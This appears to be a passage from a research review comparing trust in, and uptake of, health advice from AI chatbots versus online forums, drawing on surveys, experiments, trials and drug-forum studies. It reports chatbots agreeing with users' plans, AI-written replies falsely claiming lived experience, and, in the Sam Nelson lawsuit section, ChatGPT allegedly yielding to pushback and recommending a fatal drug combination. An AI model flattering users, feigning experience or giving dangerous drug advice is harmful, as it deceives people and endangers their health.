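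Social media users gave a different kind of reason. In KFF's second survey, 36% of those who used social media for health said a major reason was learning from people with the same condition or similar experiences, and 35% said it was getting immediate information. This suggests that people take different questions to each source. Someone newly diagnosed with diabetes might ask a chatbot what a blood test means and ask other patients how they manage restaurant meals. If a survey finds more trust in one source than the other, the reason may only be that people ask them different questions.

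Younger and poorer users are the most likely to say they use AI because care is hard to get. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000.

Uninsured adults use AI for health somewhat more than insured adults do. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* cites KFF figures for physical and mental health combined, with 40% of uninsured adults and 31% of insured adults using AI. The difference seems to come mainly from mental health, for which 30% of uninsured and 14% of insured adults had used AI. KFF found no difference by insurance in use for physical health. Pew found that uninsured people were more likely to get health information from chatbots, even after accounting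 for age, income and other factors.

People without good access to care may also have a lower opinion of the alternatives to AI. NORC found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. In the Pew survey, 47% of uninsured people who got information from health care providers rated it highly accurate, compared with 67% of insured people. Someone who seldom sees a doctor may in practice be choosing between a chatbot and strangers online, which is the comparison the national surveys cover least.

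KFF's results on privacy suggest that stated attitudes are not a reliable guide to what people do. Among AI health users, 41% had given a chatbot personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. Of those, 65% said they were concerned about the privacy of that information.

### Following and checking advice

Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked about forums and chatbots separately in a small survey, reported in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*. They surveyed 297 English-speaking people from several countries through Prolific in May 2024. Participants said whether they had followed the advice from each online source they had used for health in the past year, and whether they had cross-checked it.

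| Source | Users | Followed the advice | Cross-checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 184 (63%) | 144 (49%) |
| Health websites | 203 | 132 (65%) | 63 (31%) |
| Social media, including Reddit | 119 | 59 (50%) | 43 (36%) |
| Health community forums | 84 | 49 (58%) | 19 (23%) |
| Chatbots | 63 | 30 (48%) | 12 (19%) |
| Health apps | 54 | 31 (57%) | 6 (11%) |
| Voice assistants, such as Siri | 24 | 10 (42%) | 3 (13%) |

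Rates of following and checking were both lower for chatbots than for search engines, websites, social media and forums. Both rates were lower still for voice assistants, and health apps had a lower rate of checking than chatbots.

The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts. Yun and Bickmore report 48.4% and 19.4% for chatbots, but 30 and 12 out of 63 are 47.6% and 19.0%. Their percentages match a total of 62 people, so one chatbot user probably skipped these questions.

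This correction matters much less than the size of the group. If seven more chatbot users had followed the advice, chatbots would have matched forums. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from chatbots 6 points ahead to forums 27 points ahead. For cross-checking, two more people would have nearly closed the gap.

Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because people used the sources for different topics. Three quarters of forum users had looked up a condition or its symptoms, compared with 54% of chatbot users. Chatbot users were more likely to have asked about diet (33% against 21%) and fitness (33% against 19%), and people can trust an exercise plan without following it. The survey questions also covered a whole year, so people who used a source every week had more chances to follow its advice than people who tried it once.

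Yun and Bickmore describe people as more cautious with chatbots. People did follow chatbot advice less often, but they also checked it less often, which isn't cautious unless they had already decided to ignore it. Nobody who explained how they had checked a chatbot's answer mentioned asking a health professional, although that was the most common way of checking search engine results. Only a handful of chatbot users gave an explanation, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

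Participants also rated the accuracy and trustworthiness of each source they had used on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 on both measures for every source, including chatbots and forums. Medians on a five-point scale can hide moderate differences, but the survey gives no sign that users trusted chatbots much more or less than forums.

### Parents who trust an online group

Another survey, *Weighing the Advice of Doctors Versus Online Strangers* (LaCour, Capps and Leblanc, 2025), covered 957 people recruited through Prolific who were parents or planned to become parents soon. Participants chose one of five answers to say how they would weigh a health care provider's advice against that of "a group of users on an online parenting group".

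Half said they would mostly trust the provider, and 22% would slightly favor the provider. Another 22% would give the two equal weight. About 5% would slightly favor the group, and 1% would mostly trust it. In total, 6% preferred the group, and 28% gave it at least as much weight as the provider.

Distrust of the health care system was the strongest predictor of trust in the group. For each standard deviation increase in distrust, the odds of giving an answer more favorable to the group almost doubled, with other characteristics held constant. The odds rose by about 63% for each standard deviation increase in what LaCour and colleagues call "radical all-natural" attitudes, such as the belief that natural remedies are better than pharmaceutical drugs. Simply liking organic and natural products made no detectable difference.

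Parents who looked up more health information online were also more favorable to the group (52% higher odds per standard deviation), as were those with more negative views of vaccines (40%). Reactance, a tendency to resist when other people seem to threaten one's freedom to choose, had a smaller link (19%).

LaCour and colleagues found that white participants were more likely than others to favor the provider over the internet, and that neither gender nor income predicted the answers. They had expected to find some truth in the popular picture of affluent white mothers who prefer the internet to their doctor. The researchers point out that Black Americans have good historical and current reasons to be skeptical of medicine.

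These correlations come from a single questionnaire, so they don't show that distrust of doctors leads parents to use online groups. Parents may also start to distrust doctors after spending time in one. The question didn't specify a health problem, and a parent who values an online group's advice on getting a baby to sleep may ignore it when the baby has a fever. The question also compared one provider with several users, some of whom the parent might know by name.

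LaCour and colleagues did not offer a chatbot as an option. Parents who distrust the health care system might prefer a chatbot to the group because it is neither a doctor nor a hospital, or they might see it as another product of a large institution. In the nurse experiment, people who were skeptical of doctors thought no better of ChatGPT than others did.

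## Whether people act on the advice

No experiment appears to have tracked what people do after getting the same health advice from a chatbot and from an anonymous forum. In the most similar studies, the adviser that people rate more highly usually has no more influence on their decisions. Chatbots can still change what patients do, compared with no extra advice.

### A chatbot or a stranger

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* compared advice from a chatbot with advice from a stranger, but the decision was about charity rather than health. Of the 572 participants, about 420 made a decision and the rest served as advisers. The decision-makers entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much they would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's choice, so a generous answer could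 cost real money. Before deciding, some people discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some received no advice.

People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human adviser, and its advice as more convincing and of higher quality, each by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The published figures imply that, compared with human advice, the chatbot could have lowered the average donation by as much as £8 or raised it by as much as £3.

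Only 64% of the people who had a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, although the researchers had told everyone that the study involved no deception. The donation results and most of the ratings were the same among those who did believe it.

The human advisers were anonymous, like forum writers, but the researchers had assigned them to give advice. People on forums choose to reply, often because they have had the same problem. The advisers also wrote only about 65 words per conversation, compared with the chatbot's 525, so a detailed forum post might have received better ratings than their advice did.

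### Why people may like advice without acting on it

One explanation for the donation result is that the chatbot and the human advisers recommended similar amounts. When the chatbot named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, and the human advisers suggested £35.90. Suppose someone plans to give £27 and is advised to give £36. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.2, she moves 20% of the way toward it and gives £28.80. With a weight of 0.5, she gives £31.50. Even this large difference in weight changes her donation by only £2.70. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size, because its margin of error was about £5 either way, or roughly £3 after adjusting for what people first planned to give.

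The chatbot also did little to challenge people. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it adapted to what the user wanted. It endorsed the user's plan, openly or by implication, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Agreement can make people like an adviser more without giving them anything to act on. A man who asks a chatbot to confirm that his headaches don't need a doctor may rate the answer highly and then do what he would have done anyway.

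Firm views can have the same effect even when the advice is challenging. The amount people first planned to give accounted for about two thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. Some may have had settled giving habits, and others may have felt bound by the amount they had just stated. A patient who has taken the same painkiller for ten years may likewise find a warning about it convincing and still keep taking it.

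Self-reports can overstate how often people act on advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which about 76% of people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. But 60% of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies said the same, so the question probably counted a lot of trivial advice. Measures of behavior can instead understate the effect of advice, because few people get vaccinated or change a prescription within a few weeks, whatever anyone tells them.

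People may also discount advice they admire, perhaps because they think it is sound in general but doesn't apply to them. Showing this would require advice that clearly differs from people's first view, a question on which they could still change their minds, and a measure sensitive enough to detect the change. The donation experiment met none of these conditions well. It shows that a large advantage in ratings can leave decisions unchanged, but not that people discounted the chatbot's advice.

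### Opposite recommendations and missing reasons

In their trolley experiment, Krügel and colleagues gave people opposite recommendations, which avoids the problem of advisers who say the same thing. The advice had a large effect. They also varied whether it came with an argument, and people followed it just as readily without one, whether they thought the adviser was ChatGPT or a human. A later version of the study, *Justification optional*, describes the experiment as preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plan in advance.

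Krügel and colleagues suggest that people use advice as an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, getting a recommendation at all may matter more than its source or the argument for it. Someone torn between waiting and calling a doctor about a child's fever could be equally relieved to be told what to do by a chatbot or by a stranger on a forum. But the trolley problem they studied is an extreme case, since few people have a practiced answer to it and nobody can look up the right one.

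Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested advice on everyday choices between one's own interests and other people's. In their first study, a language model wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI, but both had the same influence on their judgments. In the donation experiment, people preferred the chatbot, but the two sources again had similar influence.

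In the second study, participants interacted with a real language model, which the researchers had set up to give either sensible or irrelevant advice in an earlier stage. The quality of that advice did not affect how persuasive the model was later. Jones and colleagues found something similar in their experiment with puzzles.

In the third study, people received a recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but absurd reasons may have made the recommendation less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response separately and go along with it if it seems good enough.

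This may limit how much the polish of a chatbot's answer matters. Readers may rate a long explanation above a two-line forum post, but if a bare recommendation persuades them just as well, they could make the same decision after reading either. How far this applies to health is uncertain, because both sets of experiments tested moral judgments about imagined situations. Patients have more at stake and so more reason to examine the arguments, but many lack the knowledge to do so.

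### Changing an estimate about health

No experiment appears to have compared the weight people give a chatbot's health advice with the weight they give a clinician's or a lay person's. The nearest evidence is *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023), an exploratory study in which people judged whether health-related statements were true. When told only that "the AI thinks that the statement is false" or that it is true, more than half moved their judgment toward the AI's answer. The effect varied somewhat with the kind of advice, but these differences were often smaller than the effect of getting any suggestion.

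This fits the finding that people will follow moral advice that comes without an argument. However, the share of people who move toward the AI's verdict doesn't measure how much weight they give it, because someone who moves a tenth of the way counts as much as someone who adopts it completely. To find out whether people would give a forum writer less weight, the researchers would also have to present the same verdict, again without an argument, as a stranger's. The stranger's verdict might have almost as much influence if most of the effect comes from having any suggestion at all.

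Researchers can also ask people what they would do next. Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the patient and say how likely they were to look for more information after reading an answer. Although participants trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' answers, they were not significantly less inclined to look further after reading them (p = .10). They were about as inclined to look further after the low-accuracy AI answers as after the doctors'. Participants were only predicting their behavior, and real patients may act differently.

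### Asking a chatbot before a hospital visit

The best evidence on real health decisions comes from *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. After patients booked an appointment online, the researchers randomly decided whether to send them a link to a medical chatbot, where they could describe their symptoms before seeing the doctor. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits, and patients were offered the chatbot for about half of them.

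The chatbot was much more cautious about medicines than about tests. It attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of those of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without any warning in 94.5% of cases. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of lawsuits, which are more likely over a harmful drug than an unnecessary scan. They sent the same patient messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found the same preference for tests, although caution about medicines varied widely.

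The care patients received matched the chatbot's advice. Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, compared with an average of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, compared with an average of 23%. The drugs they received less often included antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, which Chinese hospitals have a reputation for overprescribing. Total spending did not change significantly. Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse short-term outcomes, but their only measure was whether patients came back to the same hospital within two weeks, so it's unclear whether the changes were good for patients.

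These figures cover everyone with access to the chatbot, but patients used it before only 17% of the visits for which it was available. If access made no difference to patients who didn't use it, using the chatbot reduced the chance of a prescription by about 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by about 16.

A drop of 27 points is surprisingly large, given that most conversations had only one message and reply, and the chatbot mentioned ordinary medicines in only 59% of its replies. The hospital also sent patients a separate message encouraging them to use the tool. If that message led some non-users to prepare for their visit differently, the estimate for users is too high. The estimated effect of offering access does not depend on non-users being unaffected, so it is the safer figure.

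Doctors still decided what to prescribe, so the experiment doesn't show that patients trusted the chatbot over their doctor. In a survey after the visit, 81% of chatbot users said they had told their doctor about using it. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients learn elsewhere, and largely absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. A patient who brought in a forum thread might have a similar effect on a receptive doctor, but the experiment didn't test this.

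Stated intentions and behavior differed here too. Of the patients offered the chatbot, 84.5% said they would fully comply with the doctor's recommendations, compared with 90% of the others. But hospital records showed no meaningful difference between the groups in whether patients bought the drugs or completed the tests their doctors ordered. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and fewer answered in the chatbot group, so those who replied may not represent the rest. Both results could also be right, since a patient can buy a drug and then not take it.

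Months later, patients who had been offered the chatbot were no less likely than others to get a prescription when they visited the hospital, but they were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test. The evidence for this lasting effect on testing is weak. If the effect is real, it may be because the patients kept using other AI tools or came to expect tests.

Advice to get a test or see a doctor may be especially easy to follow, because it leaves the hard decision to somebody else. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of how patients use chatbots over time, describes a patient who consulted two chatbots. Both told her to have a clinician look inside her ear with an otoscope. She promptly sought medical care and wrote in her diary that the chatbot's role was "quite obvious". She might have gone anyway, so randomized experiments are more informative than cases like hers.

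### Talking to a chatbot about vaccination

Trials of vaccination advice can follow people from a conversation to a decision. Two such trials tested advice about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. In one, the advice changed parents' intentions but had no clear effect on vaccinations. In the other, it affected what parents did, with no clear change in their attitudes.

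In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the HPV vaccine or who weren't sure. Some parents spent at least three minutes chatting with GPT-4o, which was given their main reason for not vaccinating and instructed to encourage vaccination. It wrote in either its usual style or a shorter, more conversational one. Other parents spent at least three minutes reading their government's health information, and a control group received nothing.

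Parents rated how likely they were, from 0 to 100, to vaccinate their child within a year. Before the experiment, the average rating was 27. The table shows how much higher each group's ratings were than the control group's, after adjusting for initial ratings.

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government information | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
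| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

Parents found the chatbot in its usual style more empathetic than the government information and chose to spend about a minute longer with it, but it had no more effect on their intentions. Personalization didn't seem to help either, although the chatbot could address each parent's main objection.

None of the three approaches significantly increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. However, only 82 parents in the whole trial reported a vaccination by day 45, too few to rule out an effect. The odds of a reported vaccination were 1.72 times as high with the usual-style chatbot as with no message (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 3.31), so the chatbot may have had no effect or a large one. More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups before giving their first answer, which makes the comparison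 less reliable.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a clear effect on behavior. The trial, in early 2024, included 2,671 parents of girls in 180 middle school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China. Parents in half the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks. It drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked, which included where to get the vaccine and how to book it. Parents in the other classes had only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

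By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the other parents. Most of these were bookings, which the parents self-reported. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other group.

Parents' attitudes changed much less. The share willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. Confidence in the vaccine rose by 5 points with the chatbot and by 2.5 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Since most parents were willing to begin with, the chatbot may have helped willing parents act rather than persuaded reluctant ones. If the researchers had measured only attitudes, they would have concluded that the chatbot had little effect.

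The chatbot also led more parents to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49%, compared with 18%). Far fewer went on to book or vaccinate, but Hou and colleagues note that parents had to pay for the vaccine themselves and their preferred version was in short supply. Some parents may have accepted the advice but been unable to act on it within two weeks.

The trials' results may differ for reasons other than the Chinese chatbot being more persuasive. Its users had two weeks rather than a few minutes, and it was compared with ordinary vaccine promotion rather than a government page that parents had to read. Coordinators also sent parents the chatbot link every four days, which would have reminded them about the vaccine even if they never opened it. Sending the other parents a link to an ordinary web page just as often would have shown how much of the increase came from the chatbot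 itself.

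## Drug questions put to chatbots and to forums

In the Chinese vaccine trial, the chatbot led many more parents to consult a health professional. But people who use illegal drugs often have reasons to avoid health professionals. A doctor might disapprove of them, record their drug use or know little about the drug. For many drug questions, the practical choice is therefore between a chatbot and strangers online.

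Those who do want professional help may struggle to get it. Frank, Jawa and colleagues (2025), in *That would be such a game changer*, write that people who use drugs in the United States often cannot effectively access medical treatment or harm reduction services, which try to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. Siuda and Matuszewski (2026), in *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, explain that people in Poland often rely on each other for information because drug law is strict and harm reduction services operate mainly in larger cities.

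In *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults*, 32% of 995 Americans aged 18 to 29 said they had asked generative AI about drugs or other substances, compared with 57% who had searched Google. Of those who had asked AI, 93% had also used Google. The survey doesn't show how many of the searches led to a forum.

### What forum users know

Forum users sometimes know about a drug before anyone has studied it. Soussan and Kjellgren (2014), in *Harm reduction and knowledge exchange*, read 13,082 posts about novel psychoactive substances, which are newly designed drugs that mimic the effects of illegal ones. The posts came from the 60 busiest recent threads on three international forums in October 2013. Users and health workers had little published information about these drugs.

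Soussan and Kjellgren list the dates of the first forum thread and the first report to the European Union's drug monitoring agency for each of 30 substances. Of the 24 substances whose dates can be compared, the thread came first for 22, and by more than a year for 12 of those. A doctor who saw a patient between the two dates would have had little to consult, and today's chatbots would have had little besides the threads.

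Forum users built up knowledge in a fairly orderly way. The first people to try a substance described its effects, sometimes noting the time of each one. Others added their own experiences and compared the substance with better-known drugs. People who suspected a danger warned the whole forum, and some users helped others who were frightened or unwell after taking a drug. The forums officially banned selling drugs or linking to sellers. Soussan and Kjellgren conclude that the discussions were mainly about safety rather than recruiting new users, although they accept that such public information could increase drug use.

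Users of these forums corrected one another less reliably than the warnings might suggest. They debated how much to take, but they seldom argued about a drug's effects and mostly added to one another's accounts. They also couldn't be sure they were all describing the same drug, because some sellers hid what their products contained. Users asked experienced members to identify substances from photographs or descriptions, but a photograph cannot show what a powder contains. The people who were harmed most may never have posted about it.

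Regular readers of a drug forum may know that a particular username has given sensible advice for years, even if they have no idea who is behind it. Siuda and Matuszewski mention such reputation-based trust as one reason drug forums can reduce harm. A first-time visitor who finds a thread through a search engine doesn't know the writer's reputation.

### Psychiatrists' ratings of a Polish drug forum

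Siuda and Matuszewski had four psychiatrists rate posts from Hyperreal, the largest Polish drug forum, which had over 212,000 registered users in 2025. They collected almost 1.8 million posts and used software to find about 159,000 that discussed drugs in a medical context. They then drew 100 posts at random on each of 21 topics and picked 25 of these by hand to cover a range of substances and subjects. The psychiatrists answered 13 questions about each post on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes).

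The posts did best on accuracy and worst on safety. They averaged 3.55 for agreement with current medical knowledge and, surprisingly for a forum known for personal experience, 3.77 for not being overtly anecdotal. But they averaged only 2.33 for safety guidelines, 1.99 for information about dosage differences and 1.95 for encouraging readers to consult a specialist. The average total was 35.67 on a scale from 13 to 65, slightly below the midpoint. Siuda and Matuszewski call this moderate quality.

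A reader could therefore believe an accurate post and still be harmed by what it left out. For example, someone with a heart condition may learn how a drug affects most people but not that the risk is greater for them. The posts averaged only 2.18 for taking individual differences into account.

Twenty-five hand-picked posts can't show how accurate the forum is as a whole. The ratings also cover single posts rather than threads, so they don't account for replies that corrected a wrong post or added dangerous advice to a good one. The low score for recommending specialists may reflect who visits the forum as much as its quality, since many visitors would have reasons not to see a specialist.

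### GPT-4's replies and Reddit comments about opioid addiction

The closest study to a direct comparison is an experiment on opioid use disorder, or opioid addiction. Doctors can treat it with medications such as methadone, but many people see these as replacing one drug with another. In *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma*, Mittal, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether reading replies to questions about the disorder changed people's attitudes to the medications, to people with the disorder and to the disorder itself, including whether they thought recovery was possible.

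The questions came from Reddit communities about opioids. Some participants read the most upvoted comment on each of eight questions, others read GPT-4's replies to the same questions, and a third group read nothing. In the main study, 2,141 American adults each took part once. In a smaller study, 107 people completed 14 days, and the reading groups saw eight new questions and replies each day.

Participants reported their attitudes on five-point scales before and after. The table shows the estimated changes, with positive numbers meaning less stigma.

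| Attitude to | Study | GPT-4's replies | Reddit comments | No reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication treatment | Once | 0.248 | 0.008 | 0.113 |
| Medication treatment | 14 days | 0.435 | 0.048 | 0.092 |
| People with the disorder | Once | 0.058 | −0.112 | 0.022 |
| People with the disorder | 14 days | −0.247 | −0.303 | −0.419 |
| The disorder itself | Once | −0.229 | −0.437 | −0.164 |
| The disorder itself | 14 days | 0.193 | 0.058 | −0.022 |

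In both studies, reading GPT-4's replies improved attitudes to medication more than reading Reddit comments or reading nothing, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. After one session, GPT-4's replies also did better than the Reddit comments on the other two outcomes.

However, one session of reading GPT-4's replies left people with worse attitudes toward the disorder itself than reading nothing did (p = .005). The Reddit comments led to even worse attitudes. After 14 days, attitudes were better with GPT-4's replies than with no reading, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .055).

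The 14-day study had only 34 people in each reading group and, apart from the medication results, found no statistically significant differences between GPT-4 and the other groups. Attitudes to people with the disorder got worse in all three groups, and the estimated drop was largest among the people who read nothing. So the main reason can't be the one Mittal and colleagues suggest, that people who keep reading about the subject may start to resist attempts to change their minds.

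In both studies, after people read GPT-4's replies, stigma generally fell among those who started with the most and tended to rise among those who started with the least. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when they answer the same questions again.

Participants didn't know who had written the replies until the researchers told them at the end, so the experiment measured the effect of the text and can't show how people would react to ChatGPT's name. The researchers had told GPT-4 to write as an active Reddit user, so its replies may have differed from what a person would get by asking a chatbot directly. They had also paraphrased the Reddit comments to protect the writers' privacy.

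Readers rated GPT-4's replies as significantly more credible, informative and supportive than other readers rated the Reddit comments. These ratings don't show that readers gave GPT-4's replies more weight, because the two sets of replies said different things. GPT-4's were more optimistic, and Reddit is known for hostility to these medications. If a reader comes to agree with a comment that methadone is just another addiction, that reader has given the comment a lot of weight, but in the results the comment appears to have failed to reduce stigma.

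Comparing each group with the people who read nothing gives a rough estimate of how much one session changed readers' scores. On medication, GPT-4's replies raised scores by 0.135 points and the Reddit comments lowered them by 0.105. On attitudes to people with the disorder, GPT-4's replies raised scores by 0.036 and the comments lowered them by 0.134. On the disorder itself, both lowered scores, GPT-4's replies by 0.065 and the comments by 0.273. The comments therefore had the larger effect on two of the three outcomes, though in the wrong direction, despite being rated less credible. Researchers would need to know which attitude each reply or comment supported to tell how much weight readers gave its advice.

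The participants had all looked up health information online but didn't need any experience with opioids. The experiment therefore shows how public attitudes might change, but people deciding whether to start methadone could respond differently.

A chatbot that writes like a forum user may also claim experiences it never had. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) examined AI-written replies for online health communities and found that some claimed lived experience. These replies could earn undeserved trust because readers find first-person accounts highly credible. Other replies echoed people's doubts about addiction medication without giving the other side. GPT-4's good results on medication may therefore not hold when the person asking already distrusts the medication.

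### How good chatbots' answers to drug questions are

Giorgi, Isman and colleagues ran an early test in *Evaluating Generative AI Responses to Real-World Drug-Related Questions* (2024), using questions from recovery forums on Reddit. According to Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, clinicians often rated the AI's answers as warm and high-quality, but some were dangerous. Brenda Curtis, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the AI had endorsed detoxing at home when medical supervision was needed, given wrong helplines and failed to respond properly to suicidal thoughts. Curtis worries that an answer can sound compassionate and well informed and still contain a critical mistake.

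For *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (2026), Choo, Smith and colleagues asked each of four newer models 12 questions in July 2025. The questions covered how to avoid infections and other harm from injecting drugs, and where to find help in the Australian state of Victoria. The researchers scored the answers against a checklist based on material from harm reduction services.

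| Model | Score | Answered every question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | Yes |
| ChatGPT-4o | 77% | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 22% | No |
| Llama 4 | 18% | No |

The scores mainly measure completeness. Missing and wrong facts both earned zero points, so Llama 4's score of 18% doesn't mean that most of what it wrote was false. But some answers did contain errors. DeepSeek R1, for example, discouraged the use of equipment that lowers the risk of infection, and even ChatGPT-4o got a practical detail wrong.

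All four models used supportive language, including the two that gave the least information. DeepSeek R1 wrote that "seeking help is a sign of strength" but did not name any service where the user could get the equipment. In this small test, a supportive tone did not indicate whether an answer was useful.

Choo and colleagues wrote short, clear questions and asked no follow-ups, whereas real users may write in slang, leave out important facts or keep pressing for the answer they want. The two scorers also knew which model had written each answer. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the individual scores are probably out of date. But the test shows that, when it was run, people who put the same question to different chatbots could get a good answer, a poor one or none.

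Neither test included a forum's answers to the same questions. The Polish psychiatrists' rating of 3.55 out of 5 for accuracy and Gemini's 87% are based on different questions and scoring methods, so they can't show which source is more accurate.

### Whom people who use drugs trust

No study appears to have asked people who use drugs whether they trust chatbots or forums more. The survey of young adults compared trust in AI for substance questions and for other purposes, and many respondents may have asked about alcohol or a prescription rather than an illegal drug. Frank and colleagues interviewed 37 clients of a harm reduction service, but the interviews were about a proposed digital tool that would match people with local services.

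Organizations of people who use drugs have objected to chatbots. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs told Filter that AI combines information from many sources and may reach conclusions too general for a particular person. She also said that AI can't feel responsible for what its advice does to someone. She wants people to supervise any AI used in harm reduction, and people who use drugs to take part at every stage, from planning to evaluation.

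The objection about general advice is a good reason to prefer a counsellor who knows the person, but a weaker reason to prefer a forum, because forum writers can also generalize too much from their own reaction to a drug.

The objection about responsibility is stronger. An anonymous writer faces few consequences for bad advice, but can worry about the person who asked and check on them the next day. Soussan and Kjellgren found forum users helping people who were in trouble at that moment. It isn't known how much such concern matters to readers, or whether those who value it give forum advice more weight.

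### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a California college student, was 19 when he died of an overdose on May 31, 2025. In May 2026, his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and his stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT advised him that it was safe to combine the drugs involved in his death, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said he had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also said ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care".

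PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) describes the complaint, which says that ChatGPT at first refused to answer Nelson's questions about recreational drugs. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the chatbot's answers allegedly became more and more specific. The complaint says that ChatGPT stored a note that he had a severe substance use disorder and used it to personalize its advice. It also alleges that ChatGPT quickly changed its position when he objected to an answer. By the end, he was reportedly sending it about 1,400 messages a month.

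When Nelson's mother asked whether ChatGPT was always reliable, he allegedly answered that it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right", according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). This is close to the machine heuristic, although he seems to have been impressed by the amount of information the chatbot had rather than by its neutrality.

Accounts differ on what ChatGPT told Nelson on the last day. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the family's lawyers says that it recommended the combination without even a basic warning that it could be fatal. But PPC Land reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT had said earlier in the same conversation that mixing drugs of this kind is "how people stop breathing". If so, Nelson received both a warning and a recommendation that contradicted it,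 and he may have given the recommendation more weight because it came later and addressed how he was feeling at the time. He may also have assumed that ChatGPT had taken the danger into account.

Even if every allegation is true, the case can't show that people trust chatbots more than forums. It became known because Nelson died, and nobody knows how many people received similar answers and ignored them. It's also unclear what he would have done if he had read the same advice on a forum or received none. His remark about the internet comes from a complaint written to hold OpenAI responsible.

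The case shows how much a single-answer experiment can miss. Nelson had used ChatGPT for homework and everyday questions before he asked it about drugs, and he kept asking for about 18 months. His trust may have grown with each answer that turned out well or did no obvious harm. The complaint also blames ChatGPT's warmth, agreement and personalization, but these were all present together, so the case can't show which of them mattered.

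### Whether chatbots add risk if forums already carry the information

PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* notes that an ordinary search engine can find much of what ChatGPT shares. Imran Ahmed heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that tested ChatGPT's answers to teenagers. He accepts only part of the argument that chatbots add no risk by answering drug questions, since anyone can find the same information on a forum. He objects that ChatGPT turns the information into a plan for one person, and that people see the chatbot as a trusted companion. In the group's tests, ChatGPT also volunteered further information nearly half the time.

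When Nelson first asked ChatGPT about a drug in 2023, he said he was asking because "there isn't much information online", according to Filter. A long forum thread might have held an answer, but he would have had to find it and decide which writers to believe. A chatbot removes that work, which makes information easier to act on, whether it is right or wrong. It may also repeat a forum user's claim without the reply that corrected it, or make a mistake that nobody on a forum has made.

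The harm from each source depends on how often it is wrong and how often people follow it. The source that is wrong less often can also be the one people follow more often, as in this invented example. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot a drug question and another 1,000 look for the answer on a forum. The chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and 30% of people follow its answer. The forum is wrong 20% of the time, and 15% follow its answer. Suppose also, for now, that people follow wrong answers as often as right ones.

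| For every 1,000 readers | Chatbot | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Get a wrong answer | 50 | 200 |
| Follow a wrong answer | 15 | 30 |
| Follow a right answer | 285 | 120 |

People follow the chatbot twice as often, but it misleads half as many of them. More trust in chatbots would therefore not by itself show that they do more harm.

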